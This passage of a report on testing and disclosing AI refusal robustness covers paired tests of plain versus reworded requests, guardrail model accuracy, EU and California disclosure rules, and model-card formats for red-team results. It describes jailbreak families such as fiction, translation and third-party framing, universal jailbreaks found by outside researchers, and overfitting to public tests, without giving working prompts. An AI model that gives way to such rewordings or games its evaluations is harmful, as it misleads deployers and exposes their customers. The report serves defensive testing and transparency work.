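| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's performance did fall sharply between the two sets of prompts. Llama Guard's reported 26-point drop comes almost entirely from the sets' different mixes of prompts, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful ones in both. Granite Guardian performed consistently, but at a level few deployers would accept.

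The study doesn't show why Qwen3Guard did so much worse. Its developer may have trained it on the public prompts, but Young acknowledges that the results can't prove this. The new prompts may have been harder, and they differed in subject as well as wording. Young's team also wrote them, focusing on attacks it expected to work. With only 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, which is small compared with the 57-point drop.

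How a deployer sets up the filter also matters. Young presented the prompts to five of the models in seven templates. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one percentage point, but ShieldGemma 2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. In 11% to 14% of their responses, two models appeared to answer the prompt instead of labelling it. If the bank's software blocks only messages marked "unsafe", such a response could let the message through.

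A more basic problem for the bank is that developers train general-purpose guardrail models to catch things like violence and fraud, not customers asking which fund to buy. The bank would have to write its own rule for the filter, and no published accuracy figure would cover that rule.

### What the official guidance covers

Official guidance offers deployers general principles but little on refusals. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide to voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests, AI 800-2, for comment until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists deployers among the guide's main readers.

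The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which nine countries and the European Union cooperate on testing, built on NIST's draft in July. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers to decide exactly what they want to measure before they choose a test, and to make test conditions resemble real use as far as is practical. For a customer-facing application, that includes the prompt format, interaction style and task difficulty. It also advises testers to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. All of this advice applies to the bank, but the document does not cover refusal testing or red-teaming.

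In August NIST released another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which describes a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments around their own goals. Comments are open until 6 October. The method is closer to what the bank needs than a standard benchmark is, though it is meant for all kinds of AI systems and isn't specific to refusals.

US government agencies also deploy models, and they have begun to test them in their own setting. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that NIST's AI centre has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the government, carry out "hands-on testing within real federal workflows".

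### A paired test for the bank

The bank can apply these principles with the paired design MLCommons used, on a scale a few employees could manage in a week or two.

1. Staff write 200 plain requests based on the bank's own restriction. They cover the different kinds of personal investment advice, such as which fund to buy, when to sell and how to divide up savings. Real customer messages are a good source of wording.
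2. They reword each request once. Fifty go into another language, 50 become questions on behalf of a relative, 50 sit inside a long message about something else and 50 become requests for a story.
3. Two people who didn't write the requests check that each pair has the same aim. They do this before anyone sees the assistant's replies, so that nobody is tempted to discard inconvenient results. The step matters because, in Zhou and colleagues' study, the judge found that 18% of the indirect questions had lost their original aim.
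4. Staff add harmless controls in the same forms, such as a question in Polish about fund fees or a request for a story in which an adviser explains what a bond is.
5. They send everything to the assistant as customers will meet it, with the same model version, system prompt, temperature, filters and tools. Each request starts a new conversation, and staff record all the settings.
6. People read the replies and apply one rule: a reply fails if it steers the customer towards a particular investment, even inside a story or with a disclaimer.

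At a minute each, the 400 replies to the paired requests would take less than seven hours to read. The bank can therefore have people read them and avoid the errors of an automated judge, although the readers will make some mistakes too.

Testing single messages won't show what happens in long conversations. To find out, the bank could put some of its pairs at the end of a realistic exchange of 10 or 20 messages, using the same exchange for both forms in a pair.

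### Working out the result

Suppose the bank gets these results, in which "refused" means that the assistant gave no personal investment advice.

| | Reworded request refused | Reworded request answered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request refused | 166 | 18 |
| Plain request answered | 4 | 12 |

The assistant refused 184 of the plain requests (92%) and 170 of the reworded ones (85%), so the gap is 7 percentage points. The 178 pairs with the same result in both forms cancel out. The gap depends only on the 18 pairs where rewording defeated a refusal and the four where it produced one:

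gap = (*b* − *c*) / *n* = (18 − 4) / 200 = 7%

To find the margin of error, give each pair a score of 1 if rewording defeated a refusal, −1 if it produced one and 0 if nothing changed. The gap is the average score. The variance of the scores is the average of their squares minus the square of their average, or (*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)². Dividing by *n* and taking the square root gives the standard error of the average:

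standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(22 − 0.98) / 200 ≈ 2.3%

The 95% confidence interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.5 to 11.5 points. The bank can be fairly confident that rewording of this kind weakens the assistant's refusals, but it can't tell whether the effect is slight or serious.

Pairing makes the estimate more precise. If the bank had used 200 plain requests and reworded versions of 200 different requests, and had found the same two refusal rates, the interval would have run from 0.8 to 13.2 points. Sample size matters more. With 50 pairs and results in the same proportions, the interval would have run from −2 to 16 points, and the bank couldn't have ruled out that rewording made no difference.

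The deployer can also look at the 22 pairs that changed. If rewording had no overall effect, each pair would be as likely to change in one direction as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4 would happen about 0.4% of the time. McNemar's test, which Young used to compare guardrail models, is based on the same idea. Its statistic is (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*), where *b* and *c* are the numbers of pairs that changed in each direction. Here it is 8.9, well above the usual threshold of 3.84.

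Some of the 22 changes may have nothing to do with wording, since the assistant might answer the same request differently on another day. These random changes should go in both directions about equally, so they don't create a gap on average, but they make any real gap harder to measure. The bank can see how common they are by sending the plain requests again.

The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. If staff had written only 50 requests and reworded each in four ways, they would still have 200 pairs, but the results for the same request would tend to be similar and the interval would be too narrow. In AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of benchmark results, NIST recommends a type of statistical model that can account for such groupings, but writing 200 separate requests is simpler.

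### Acting on the result

The list of failures is more useful to the bank than the total. Suppose 13 of the 18 defeated refusals involved requests for stories. The bank could add a line about fiction to the system prompt, but it would have to rerun the whole test, because Park and colleagues' results show that editing the system prompt can have unintended effects.

The second test needs new requests. If the bank keeps adjusting its instructions until the assistant passes the original 200, it will learn only that the assistant can handle those 200. Qwen3Guard's developer may have made this mistake. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests for the US government, says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models overfit to tests that circulate widely, so the test data has to stay private. The bank could write 400 pairs at the start and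 hold back half of them for the second test.

The harmless controls show whether a fix also makes the assistant refuse requests it should answer. If the assistant now refuses every story that contains a recommendation and also refuses 20 of 50 harmless stories about money, it has learned to avoid stories. The bank might accept this, since few customers want fiction from their bank. Refusing 20 of 50 harmless questions in Polish would be much less acceptable.

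A good test result also goes out of date. NIST (2026) gives drift and unforeseen outputs as reasons to keep measuring AI systems after deployment. The bank should repeat the test whenever it changes one of the items listed at the start of this section, and every few months in case the developer has changed something without telling the bank.

### What the test can't show about determined attackers

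The bank's staff fixed their rewordings before they saw any replies, whereas a determined attacker reads each reply, changes approach and keeps whatever works. The upper end of the interval, 11.5 points, is a limit on the average effect of rewordings like the ones in the test. It does not cover the best rewording that someone could find in a week. If a fifth form of wording worked on 80% of requests, the bank's result would be the same, because nobody tried it.

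A gap of zero wouldn't show how well the assistant resists attackers either. To learn that, the bank would have to let skilled people search the finished assistant for weaknesses and record how long the search took, as the UK AI Security Institute does with leading models.

The bank may reasonably decide not to pay for much of this. Someone who spends an evening tricking the assistant into naming a fund gains very little, but a customer who gets a recommendation by accident may put her savings into that fund. Accidental rewording is the bigger risk for the bank, and the paired test measures it directly. For a company whose assistant could help someone break into a computer network, the determined attacker matters more, and the company would need more testing than 200 pairs of requests.

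## What must developers disclose about adversarial testing, and to whom?

The developer of the bank's model may already have had skilled people search for ways around the model's refusals, which the bank can't afford to do itself. The law partly determines how much of the results the bank can get. In the EU, regulators can demand test results that a company building on the model has no clear right to see. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but only for catastrophic risks.

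### Two lists in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which include the language models behind chatbots. The European Commission's *Article 53*, in the version of 27 July 2026, gives developers of these models two separate documentation duties.

One duty of developers is to keep a technical file that includes the model's testing process and evaluation results. They must provide it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents, which for models with "systemic risk" include a detailed description of evaluation results and of adversarial testing. A systemic risk is one specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health or security.

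The other duty is to inform downstream providers, the Act's term for companies that build the model into their own systems. The bank would be one if it built its own assistant. If it bought a finished assistant, the supplier would be the downstream provider, and the bank would have to ask the supplier for the information.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information developers must give these companies. It includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, licence, size and accepted formats, but not test results. The developer must provide information about the data used for testing, where applicable, so the bank might learn where the test questions came from but not how the model scored on them.

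The bank could argue that it is owed more than the list, because Article 53 also requires the information to give downstream providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A tendency to recommend funds whenever a customer asks for a story is surely a limitation. But the developer could reply that a general warning about jailbreaks is enough, and the Act lets it protect trade secrets. Article 53 doesn't specify how detailed the information has to be.

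Some developers have neither duty to the bank. The Act exempts models released under a free and open-source licence, with public weights and information about their architecture and use, unless they have systemic risk. Depending on their licences, this exemption could cover small open-weight models like the three in MLCommons' 2026 test.

The Commission can amend both annexes as the technology develops, so it could add test results to Annex XII without proposing a new Act.

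### The documentation form

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with these duties. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to documenting a standard set of facts about each model. The accompanying *Model Documentation Form* marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers or some combination of these.

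The form has no field for safety test results, such as refusal rates, whoever the reader is, although developers must report the energy used in training to at least two significant figures. The missing field is a little surprising, since Article 53 includes evaluation results in the technical file for every model, not only those with systemic risk.

All three groups of readers get a description of intended uses, with a recommended length of 200 words. The developer can describe either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts, so the bank may receive a list of suitable applications with nothing about what is out of scope. The description has to match what the developer has already stated in its terms, instructions and sales materials, so the bank could probably have found most of it without the form.

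A more useful part of the chapter lets downstream providers ask for more information. Signatories must supply it if the provider needs it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations relevant to its own system, again subject to trade secret protection. They normally have 14 days to answer.

The bank should therefore send specific questions, because a developer can answer "Is the model safe?" with a link to the model card. The bank could ask how many requests for regulated advice the developer tested, how many of them were reworded, and how often the model gave the advice in each case. If the developer has never run such a test, the bank will at least know that it has to run its own.

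### Safety reports that the public sees in summary

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) provides the evidence closest to what the bank wants. It covers only models with systemic risk, and the Commission expects it to apply to a small number of developers. Signatories commit to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking.

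They also commit to giving the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model, or up to 15 business days later if they send an interim report first. In the report, the developer lists the topics on which it intends the model to refuse, provides all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, and explains how it ran and scored each test. It also describes its safeguards and their limitations, and explains why the safeguards are robust enough.

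For each relevant evaluation, the developer includes at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. From five samples, the AI Office can see what the test requests looked like and judge whether the scoring seems sensible, but it can't confirm a low failure rate. If 2% of responses were unsafe, the chance that five random samples would include at least one of them is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%.

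The public gets much less. Signatories publish a summarised report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they can remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards. A developer doesn't have to publish even this if the model counts as at least as safe as one that has already been fully assessed.

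| EU document | Which models | Who receives it | Evidence on adversarial tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex XII information | General-purpose models, except exempt open-source ones | Companies building on the model | None listed |
| Annex XI file | The same, with extra contents for systemic risk | Authorities, on request | Evaluation results and adversarial testing, for systemic risk |
| Model Report | Systemic risk, if the developer has signed the Code | AI Office, around release | All relevant results, methods and samples |
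| Published summary | As for the Model Report, where necessary | Anyone | High-level description |

Developers have good reason to withhold some details of adversarial testing. Publishing a prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards is dangerous, and attackers could use even a table of success rates by subject to decide where to start. The case for withholding the number of requests, the number of attempts or the overall success rate is much weaker, because a developer could share those figures with the bank without helping anyone attack the model.

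The safety chapter gives outsiders another way to obtain evidence. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe under the Code. They agree not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. They also normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. A deployer may therefore learn more about jailbreaks from an outside evaluator's paper than from anything the developer has to publish.

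### State laws in the United States

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires public disclosure from developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must publish a transparency report that covers its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, the languages it supports and a few other basic facts. A model card or system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

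Most of this is the older kind of information about intended use. For example, a developer can list Polish as a supported language without reporting whether the model refuses as reliably in Polish as in English.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can.

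SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, which doesn't include a fall in the value of shares. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons such as chemical or biological ones, a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The bank's assistant could recommend unsuitable funds to every customer without coming close to meeting this definition.

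Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. If a developer's framework commits it to testing its safeguards against jailbreaks before every release, skipping the test would break the law. A developer with a vaguer framework would have less to comply with. The framework also explains how the developer decides whether a modified model needs a new report, so the bank can't assume that every update affecting refusals will come with one.

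An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as "a very light-touch approach" and much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill the governor vetoed.

Other states are adding their own rules. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An audit could give deployers valuable evidence about refusals if the auditor reran some of the developer's tests with new wording, but an auditor who checked only that the developer had followed its own procedures could approve a model card whose figures came entirely from plain requests.

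### Reworded requests, benchmarks and error margins

The AI Act's documentation duties, the Code's commitments and SB 53 do not require developers to report separate results for plain and reworded requests, use a particular benchmark, or report error margins.

The AI Act comes closest to addressing adversarial wording. Article 55, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires developers of these models to conduct and document adversarial testing, which will often involve rewording requests. But a developer could meet this requirement by red-teaming without running any paired tests.

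The one paired comparison the Code requires of developers is between a model's risks with its safeguards in place and its risks when testers have drawn out its full capabilities. This helps to show what the safeguards achieve, but not how much of that protection disappears when a user rewords a request.

The Code also comes closest to requiring error margins. The European Commission's safety chapter sets a standard of "high scientific and technical rigour" for evaluations. Its glossary gives examples of how developers might show this, including large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and repeated tests with prompts of different strength. These are only examples, so a developer could try to show rigour in other ways, without reporting error margins.

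Lawmakers had some reason not to name a benchmark. Benchmarks become saturated, as OpenAI's older refusal test did, and one written into law would be slow to replace. Developers would also have a strong incentive to train for it. These objections don't apply to requiring developers to report error margins, how many requests they tested, and whether any were reworded, because that information would be useful whichever benchmark a developer chose.

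### When a safety claim could be misleading

SB 53 prohibits developers of the models it covers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how the developers manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

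Suppose a developer accurately reports in its model card that its model refused 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. All the requests were plainly worded, and the developer's own red team has found a rewording that works 80% of the time. The law covers misleading statements as well as false ones. A reader would probably take the 99% as evidence that the model is hard to misuse, and the developer knows that it isn't.

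A court might not agree, because SB 53 doesn't define "materially" or "misleading". The developer's position would be worse if it had also claimed that the model was "robust to misuse", and better if it had stated next to the figure that it had tested only plain requests.

A developer that had never tested reworded requests could more easily claim good faith, since it wouldn't know of any failure. The law could therefore discourage thorough testing. The exception limits this incentive by also requiring the statement to be reasonable. It would be hard to defend calling a model robust without having tried any jailbreaks, given how often published tests have found that they work.

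Rules for users and aims for the model carry less legal risk for a developer than measurements do, because rules and aims are hard to prove false. A cautious lawyer might advise a developer to publish more of them and fewer measurements, although a large developer would still have to summarise the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments.

A good-faith exception should protect honest mistakes in a card, such as the GPT-6 Astra health scores that OpenAI corrected. SB 53's rule on false statements probably wouldn't have applied to those scores anyway, unless they were relevant to catastrophic risk.

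Outsiders will often struggle to discover that a developer left out an unfavourable result. Employees responsible for dealing with critical safety risks are among the people most likely to know, and California's SB 53 protects them if they report a suspected violation to the state's Attorney General. But their reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a deployer might not hear of the problem for a long time.

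The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. It applies only to large developers, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A deployer that relied on a misleading card would get none of the money.

The bank has even less to gain from this rule, because a false claim about investment advice has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Laws on contracts and misleading advertising might help, depending on where the bank is and what the developer promised. The bank would be better protected if its contract included the figures it was relying on, the model version, the test requests and the rule for judging replies. "The model refuses requests for investment advice" would be a poor contract term, because the parties could disagree about whether it describes an aim or a result.

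## How could red-team and benchmark results be added to model cards?

Developers could use the original model card format to report how wording affects refusals, because the form of a request can be one of the factors that Mitchell and colleagues asked them to report on.

They also asked for results on combinations of factors. Suppose the bank's model refuses 95% of plain English requests for personal investment advice, 94% of the same requests in Polish and 90% of English requests for a story. The bank might expect it to refuse about 89% of requests for stories in Polish, but the true rate could be 60%, and the bank would have to test that combination to find out.

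Mitchell and colleagues point out that some drugs tested only on men led to overdoses in women, and that in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require trial results for separate groups. A refusal rate based only on plain requests has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show how the model responds to reworded ones.

The 2018 model card format has no fields for several things that affect a refusal rate, such as which judge scored the responses, how many attempts were made and which filters were in use. Newer proposals would add fields for some of these.

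### What newer formats would require

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on how developers report test results and presents a short form for general-purpose models. The developer lists the languages tested, then each benchmark with its score, metric and prompting method. Safety tests and outside risk assessments have their own rows.

The researchers filled in the form for several models. The card for OLMo 2 7B Instruct has nine results on capabilities and one on safety, a score of 80.6 with no metric. The card for Qwen3 4B Base has 11 results on capabilities and none on safety, and neither card lists an outside assessment. The blanks are useful because a deployer can see what is missing. The 80.6 is less useful because a reader can't tell from the card what it is a percentage of, or whether any of the requests were reworded. The form has a column for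 "alternative prompting", but it covers how the tester presented the benchmark, for example with worked examples, not how users might phrase a request.

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, proposed Fairness Cards for reporting bias in generated content. They had a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four kinds of task, and counted how often it used stereotyped words. They assumed a typical auditor would flag a problem at a rate of 5%. The rate was above 5% for all four groups when the model continued a story, but for none of them when it wrote a human resources memo. Two honest auditors could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the model if they had tested different tasks.

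The developer would list on a Fairness Card the families of prompts, the paraphrases in each family and how it chose them. The developer would also give error margins, describe any filters around the model and state whether it counted refusals. The researchers write that such a standard would be less urgent if large studies found that results barely changed with the prompt. MLCommons has already found large differences in refusals between kinds of rewording.

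In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) focused on how developers run their tests. They consulted 23 experts and wrote a checklist, with a three-page template, for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers who follow it name the exact model version and active safeguards, give the number of test items and runs, and state whether they compared an automatic grader with human graders. They also say which results would have changed their conclusions.

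Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports met seven of the 23 criteria. For example, no developer included a sample question or said what would have disproved its conclusions. Each of the other 16 criteria was met, fully or in part, by at least one report. All three researchers had worked on STREAM, and the developers had written their reports before it existed, so the study tested the checklist rather than developers' willingness to use it.

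In one of their examples, OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had hidden this difference, just as a test with plain requests can hide a difference between two models' refusals.

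STREAM covers what a model can do and leaves out red-teaming, so it needs some adapting for refusals. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) come closer to what red-teaming needs in *Audit Cards*, which proposes that testers report who they are, what access, time and money they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. They scored 20 existing reports from 0 to 2 on how fully they covered each subject. The average was 1.25 for what the testers evaluated, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment.

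### Floors and grades

A card could also include an outside assessment of whether the model meets FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, a list of known types of jailbreak that a model should withstand. To meet it, a developer's safeguards must stop every known or easily found jailbreak of these types from reliably getting usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues describe the standard as a minimum, so a model that meets it may still be insecure. Failing it means that the model is open to attacks that other developers' existing defences can stop. FAR.AI suggests in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

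MLCommons grades systems by how often they respond unsafely. To earn "Excellent", a system must do so no more than 0.1% of the time. The other grades depend on how the system compares with a reference, one of the smaller models. A system is "Good" if its unsafe-response rate is between half and one and a half times the reference's. If the reference responds unsafely to 20% of reworded requests, a system that does so for 29% still gets "Good". A deployer would need the underlying rates to judge whether a "Good" system is safe enough to use.

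Both verdicts can help a deployer rule out weak models, but they don't help the bank with investment advice, because FAR.AI didn't test it and MLCommons left it out of its latest release.

### A specimen entry

An entry for the bank's model could combine the most useful parts of these formats. The numbers below are invented. The testers wrote 300 plain requests for personal investment advice and reworded each in five ways. A reply failed if it recommended a particular investment, even with a disclaimer.

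| Form of request | Failed, of 300 | Failure rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 9 | 3% (2–6%) |
| On someone else's behalf | 12 | 4% (2–7%) |
| Another language | 15 | 5% (3–8%) |
| Inside a longer message | 18 | 6% (4–9%) |
| Structured format | 39 | 13% (10–17%) |
| Fiction or role-play | 66 | 22% (18–27%) |
| At least one reworded form | 84 | 28% (23–33%) |

The rest of the entry describes the test, and each field helps the bank with a decision.

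| Field | Specimen entry | What the bank can decide |
|---|---|---|
| System | Version 4.2, business service, filters on, no system prompt, temperature 1 | Whether the figures apply to the service it is buying |
| Attempts | One per wording; in a separate run, 8 of 100 plain requests failed at least once in 10 attempts | Whether to limit repeated requests |
| Worst family | Fiction or role-play; 21% failed in a second test with 200 new requests | What to cover in its instructions and test first |
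| Judge | An AI model that missed 10 of 100 failures and wrongly flagged 3 of 300 acceptable replies | Whether a small difference between models means anything |
| Harmless controls | The model refused 2 of 100 in plain form and 14 of 100 as fiction | Whether ordinary customers will get needless refusals |
| Tester | An outside firm that chose the requests; the developer paid | How much testing to repeat itself |
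| Date | 3–7 August; new test due after any change to the model or filters | When to ask for new results |
| Withheld | All reworded requests; an independent reviewer holds them | Whom to ask for confirmation |

If the card gave only the plain rate, the bank would expect about three failures in 100 requests. The full entry shows that the rate for fiction is about seven times as high. The bank might accept this higher rate, because few of its customers will ask for stories, but look more closely at the rate for other languages.

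The difference between 3% in English and 5% in another language may be due to chance. To check, the bank needs to know how many pairs changed in each direction, so the card should include those counts. Suppose ten requests failed only in translation and four failed only in English. The gap would be 2 points, with an interval from about −0.4 to 4.4, so the bank couldn't conclude that translation weakens the model's refusals.

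Testing the worst family again with new requests corrects for a different problem. When a tester tries five families and reports the highest rate, that rate is likely to be a little too high, because which family scores highest depends partly on chance. This bias matters more for small samples than for the 300 requests here.

Judge error has little effect on the main finding. If the judge's error rates hold for the whole test, the true rates are about 2% for plain requests and 24% for fiction.

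Scale AI's FORTRESS leaderboard is a precedent for including harmless controls. It shows two scores side by side for each model, one for harmful content and one for over-refusal. In the specimen, the model already refuses 14% of harmless fiction requests. If the bank instructs it to be more careful with stories, that figure will probably rise.

Adding these results could make model cards too long. Mitchell and colleagues imagined a card of one or two pages. This entry alone would fill most of a page, and busy deployers might not read a card with entries for all of MLCommons' 11 hazards. A developer could instead put three figures per subject on the front page (the plain rate, the worst family's rate and the refusal rate for harmless controls) and link to the rest. Dhar and colleagues propose similar links to longer documents about each benchmark. They also recommend studying how people use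 the forms, which would show whether deployers understand three figures better than a full table.

The number of test messages shouldn't be a serious obstacle for a large developer. The main test would need 19,800 replies (300 requests in six forms for each of 11 hazards), while FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts for its first leaderboard. Writing good requests and checking the judge would take more staff time than collecting the replies. A small developer might reasonably start with the two or three subjects its customers care about most.

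### Reporting a search for failures

Red-teaming needs a separate entry because it finds failures without showing how common they are. An entry for the bank's model could read as follows, again with invented details:

> Four outside testers, three of them with experience of breaking other models, spent 60 hours in total on the business service with its filters on. They found three methods that each worked on at least 15 of 20 set requests, the first after five hours. The developer fixed two of the methods within three weeks, but the third still works. The testers then tried 20 new variants of each fixed method, and four variants of one method worked and none of the other.

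The testers' hours and experience show how hard the failures were to find. Finding three jailbreak methods in 60 hours is worse than finding three in 6,000. Without this information, a count of failures can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. For example, a model that nobody attacks will have no known jailbreaks. OpenAI's figure of 700,000 GPU hours of testing on GPT-5.6 measures effort but not results.

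Knowing how much effort testers spent also helps a reader interpret a search that finds nothing. If testers of this skill found new methods at a steady average rate, 60 hours without success would still be compatible with a rate of one method every 20 hours. Real searches are less regular, because testers learn as they go and may run out of ideas.

If two teams work separately, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate roughly how many methods remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds six methods, the other finds five, and two are the same. The second team has found a third of the first team's methods. If it has also found a third of all methods, the total is about 15. The teams have found nine between them, so about six remain. Ecologists use this reasoning to estimate animal populations. Here the estimate would probably be too low, because both teams are likely to find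 the easy methods and miss the hard ones.

Developers need to test a fix with new variants because they can block one exact message without correcting the weakness behind it. Timm and colleagues recommend that developers turn the jailbreaks they find into tests for later models. This is sensible, but the card should report those results separately, because a perfect score on old failures shows only that the fixes still work.

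GPT-5.6 Sol shows why a card needs both kinds of entry. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it among 1,500 fixed attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing in August 2026, report that someone had found one that got the model to help with cyberattacks. A card with only FAR.AI's result would have made Sol look safer than it was, but readers would still need that result to know how well Sol resisted common attacks.

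Many failures found by outsiders may never reach model cards. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies' reward programmes for jailbreaks that help with weapons required participants to keep findings secret, even after a fix, unless the company agreed otherwise. Barton-Cooper says he sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Both authors find jailbreaks or run teams that do, so they would benefit from better treatment of researchers, but they quote the secrecy terms from the companies' own rules.

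They propose that developers publish their criteria for judging how serious a jailbreak is, and that researchers be free to describe their findings in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed. An independent clearing house would publish the number of jailbreaks for each model, their severity and the time the developer took to fix them. A deployer could copy these figures into its comparison of models.

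The clearing house is only a proposal, but parts of it already exist. Since 1988 a coordinating centre has accepted reports of software flaws and arranged fixes with the companies affected. In July 2026 university researchers released a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the same centre. Anthropic and several other companies have published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. Anthropic also lets anyone report cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 without a secrecy agreement.

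### Would more detail help attackers?

A card that names the worst family of rewording gives attackers a place to start. For investment advice this hardly matters, but for weapons it might. MLCommons faced this problem with its 2026 results. Maple and colleagues treated each decision to publish as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one. They divided their material into three tiers:

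- **Public:** each system's overall grade and Resilience Gap, average results by hazard and by type of attack, the scoring rules and the judge's error rates
- **For authorised auditors and researchers:** the attacks, the reworded requests, the replies, the human labels and the judge's exact configuration
- **Unpublished for now:** each system's results by hazard and by type of attack

MLCommons plans to publish results in the last tier once it can attach error margins that reflect the judge's mistakes as well as chance. But for indiscriminate weapons, it will probably keep publishing only averages across systems. It expects to publish results for individual systems on child sexual exploitation, because specialists advised that these would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

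MLCommons has tried this approach once. A member organisation reviewed its attack software, which is better than no review but less independent than a review by an outsider. The main drawback for deployers is that the results they need, those for one model on one subject, are in the unpublished tier. The specimen entry discloses more than MLCommons does, though a developer might reasonably leave out the individual families for the most dangerous subjects.

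FAR.AI also published a redacted report and offers the full version to governments, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers, a list that doesn't include banks. McCaslin and colleagues suggest an arrangement that would suit a bank better, in which the developer shows the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. The bank wouldn't see the requests, but it would know that an independent body had checked them.

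### Keeping the test difficult

Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to use public datasets so that others could check the results. But developers can train their models on public jailbreak requests until the score improves, even if the models handle unfamiliar wording no better. Maple and colleagues cite research that found most public benchmarks stop being useful almost immediately.

Keeping requests private helps, and MLCommons already does this with its reworded ones. It also keeps the judge's configuration private, since developers could otherwise train models to satisfy the judge. But it took the plain requests from a public practice set. If a developer had trained on that set, its model would do unusually well on the plain requests, and the gap between its plain and reworded results would look too large. MLCommons plans to take future plain requests from its private set.

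To test a model that runs on its developer's servers, the tester has to send private requests to those servers, where the developer could keep them. MLCommons limited its first full release to open-weight models partly to control who kept the data. A test of hosted models therefore needs either an agreement that the developer won't keep the requests or a regular supply of new ones. Other researchers have built a benchmark that generates new requests for this purpose.

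Replacing the test requests makes it harder to compare results over time, because the new ones may be easier or harder. A tester could replace half of them each year and report the two halves separately. If last year's model fails 10% of each half and this year's fails 2% of the old half but 9% of the new half, the developer has probably trained on the old requests or very similar ones. If this year's model fails 2% of each half, the improvement is more likely to be real.

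### Old results and flattering tests

Even a good result describes one version of a system on one date. Mitchell and colleagues recommended updating the card with each new release. Staufer and colleagues also recommended that testers state in advance what would make their findings obsolete, such as substantial fine-tuning or a change to part of the system, and whether they planned to repeat the test. The date field in the specimen follows this advice.

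Outsiders already retest models. FAR.AI, for example, has tested successive versions of models from three companies and promises to update its leaderboard as new ones appear. A card could link to such a page, as long as the card gave the version and date of each result. Otherwise a developer could keep advertising a good score from a version it no longer sells.

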